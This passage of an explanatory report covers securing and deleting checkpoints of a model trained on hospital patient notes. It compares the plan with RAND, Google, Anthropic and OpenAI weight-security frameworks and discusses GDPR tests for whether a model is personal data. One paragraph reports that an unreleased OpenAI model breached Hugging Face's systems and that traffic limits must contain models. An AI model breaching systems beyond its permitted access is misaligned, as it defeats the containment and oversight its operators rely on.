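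The release leaves out the 32-bit master weights, Adam's moments and the data loader's token buffer, so people who download it get neither recent gradients nor readable notes.

Anyone who has the model can still compare it with the original Llama 3 8B, which is public, so every attack that needs a checkpoint from before the private training remains possible. Differential privacy during training would limit what this comparison could reveal. Removing parts of the file afterwards does not have the same effect.

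### Deleting the rest and destroying the key

The group has kept all 24 checkpoints until now in case an earlier one turned out better than the last. Once the release file has passed its tests, the engineers delete:

- the full checkpoints and the weights-only copies made for evaluation
- backups, including old versions that the storage service keeps after a deletion
- the notes, token IDs and any dumps on the rented server's disk
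- copies that engineers made on their own computers

The training team overwrites the GPU memory and restarts the server before returning it to the provider, so that the next customer doesn't find data from the last training batch.

Finally, the engineers destroy the run key. Every full checkpoint then becomes unreadable, including any backup they missed, because nobody can decrypt the file keys. The NSA lists this method, called cryptographic erase, among the ways to clear drives before reuse. The engineers also destroy the separate evaluation key used for the weights-only copies.

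Destroying the keys prevents anyone who later finds an old encrypted copy from reading it, even an employee of the storage company. It doesn't protect unencrypted copies or a checkpoint that a thief already took along with its file key. Many key services wait several days before a deletion becomes final, and the copies can still be decrypted if a backup of the key exists.

The group can't resume this exact run afterwards. It can still train the model further from the release file by starting Adam's moments at zero, which is usually good enough for fine-tuning.

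### Which measures have evidence behind them

Some of this advice follows from experiments on models and GPUs. The rest is ordinary security practice for any valuable file.

| Measure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Renting the whole server | Experiments with GPUBreach and LeftoverLocals, mostly on GPUs that large training runs don't use |
| Restricting who can write checkpoints | Demonstrations of code in pickle files; a reported attack on training at ByteDance |
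| Encrypting files before upload | General practice; AI Psychiatry and Zen show that it doesn't protect memory |
| Controlling debuggers and dumps | Models rebuilt from memory images in the laboratory |
| Logging reads | General practice; the Uber theft shows that valid logins can raise no alarm |
| Limiting outgoing traffic | Arithmetic and Anthropic's use of it, without published test results |
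| Removing optimizer state | Adam's formulas and one old gradient found in Pythia; no measured attack on private text |
| Deleting intermediate checkpoints | Experiments that recovered text by comparing two models |
| Destroying the key | General practice |

If the group can't put every protection in place, it should start with access rights and credentials. Stolen credentials led to the losses at Fireworks and its customers, while the attacks on GPU memory and optimizer state come from laboratory experiments or calculations.

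### How the plan compares with official guidance

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the US research organization RAND, is the best-known guidance on protecting models. It defines five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 organized criminals and insiders, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. According to a summary of the same title from Irregular, Lahav's company, the report describes 38 distinct attack methods.

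Each level comes with example measures. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) quotes RAND's caution that these are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to research know-how. A traffic limit would not protect this know-how, which can leak in a short conversation.

The hospital's plan would probably rate around level 2, even though two-person approval and traffic limits resemble measures that Google associates with level 3. Google's intermediate level, 2+, may include background checks, a team that watches for dishonest employees, and staff ready to respond to attacks at any hour. A hospital is unlikely to have all of these for one training run.

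RAND's levels also assume that the weights are the most valuable thing to steal. That is true for a leading laboratory, but the hospital is most concerned about the patient notes. NSA's guidance suits the hospital better because it is about data. It recommends encrypting data in storage, in transit and during processing, and giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. By extension, the hospital should protect its checkpoints as strictly as the notes.

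The laboratories' published commitments resemble the hospital's plan, with more people and money behind them:

| Company | Published measures or goals | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 100 controls, including two-person approval and traffic limits | Aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state |
| OpenAI | Encrypted weights, approval by several people, detailed logs, restricted outgoing traffic | Describes kinds of measures, not how strong each one is |
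| Google | Level 2+ for models that could greatly help cyberattackers; levels 3 and 4 for models that speed up or automate AI research | Level 4 depends on the whole industry adopting it |

The OpenAI entries come from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. None of these documents shows how well the measures have worked against a real attacker.

Anthropic also narrowed its security standard in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders, including those working for a state, from the attackers the standard has to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security close to RAND's level 4 for the most dangerous models, but only as a goal for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that a careful company that paused alone would leave AI development to less careful ones. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to strengthen its systems broadly by July 2027 and doubts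 that isolated networks will be feasible within one to two years.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model was behind a breach of Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI is rewriting its main safety document. For such models, a limit on outgoing traffic has to contain the model as well as keep thieves from taking it. The hospital's 8-billion-weight model is far less capable, so the risk of it breaching other systems hardly affects the hospital's plan.

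### When a model counts as personal data

Patient notes are personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. If the trained model is personal data too, the hospital needs a legal basis for sharing it and has duties toward the patients. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the law. In an opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Personal data can remain in the weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. Authorities have to decide case by case, and they should treat a model as anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

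- someone extracts the person's data directly from the model
- someone obtains it, intentionally or not, by asking the model questions

The EDPB describes the permitted likelihood as "insignificant". Authorities consider every method someone is reasonably likely to use, along with its cost, the time it takes and the technology available. They also consider what could happen if the model leaked. Because an unknown number of people can attack a public model, it may need stronger evidence than one that only employees can use.

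Applied to the invented case, this test would probably give different answers for different files. These are estimates, since no authority has ruled on such files here:

| File | Probable result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | Personal data | The token buffer can contain patient notes that anyone with the tokenizer can read |
| Weights used only in the hospitals | Depends on tests and access controls | Few people can attack the model, but it may have memorized notes |
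| Published weights | Hardest to defend as anonymous | Anyone can compare them with Llama 3 8B |
| Encrypted checkpoint after key destruction | Probably no longer personal data | Nobody has a realistic way to read it |

To test the weights, the engineers could add notes about 100 invented patients before training, as Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues did with invented phrases, and then try to recover them with the strongest known attacks. If they succeed, real patients' notes are probably at risk too, and the group should not publish the model. If they fail, that is evidence of safety only against the attacks they tried, as the EDPB points out, and new attacks appear every year.

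The group should keep records of the tests, the training method and the deletions. If an authority can't confirm that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the hospital has failed to show that it complied with the law.

The GDPR generally forbids processing health data unless a specific exception applies, and the EDPB left that rule out of its analysis. The hospital needs an exception for the training itself, whether or not the finished model is anonymous.

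The company that rents out the GPUs also has duties. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. But a company that processes data on a hospital's behalf has to take the hospital's point of view. The notes are therefore personal data for the GPU provider even if its own staff could not identify any patient. An independent research institute that received the same masked notes for its own purposes could judge them from its own position, and might be able to treat them as anonymous.

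These rules may still change. The public consultation on the draft ran until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy (2026). Captain Compliance (2026) reports that EU institutions were also negotiating reforms that could alter the definition of personal data. The hospital should check the rules again before it publishes the weights, because it can't recall a file that others have downloaded.
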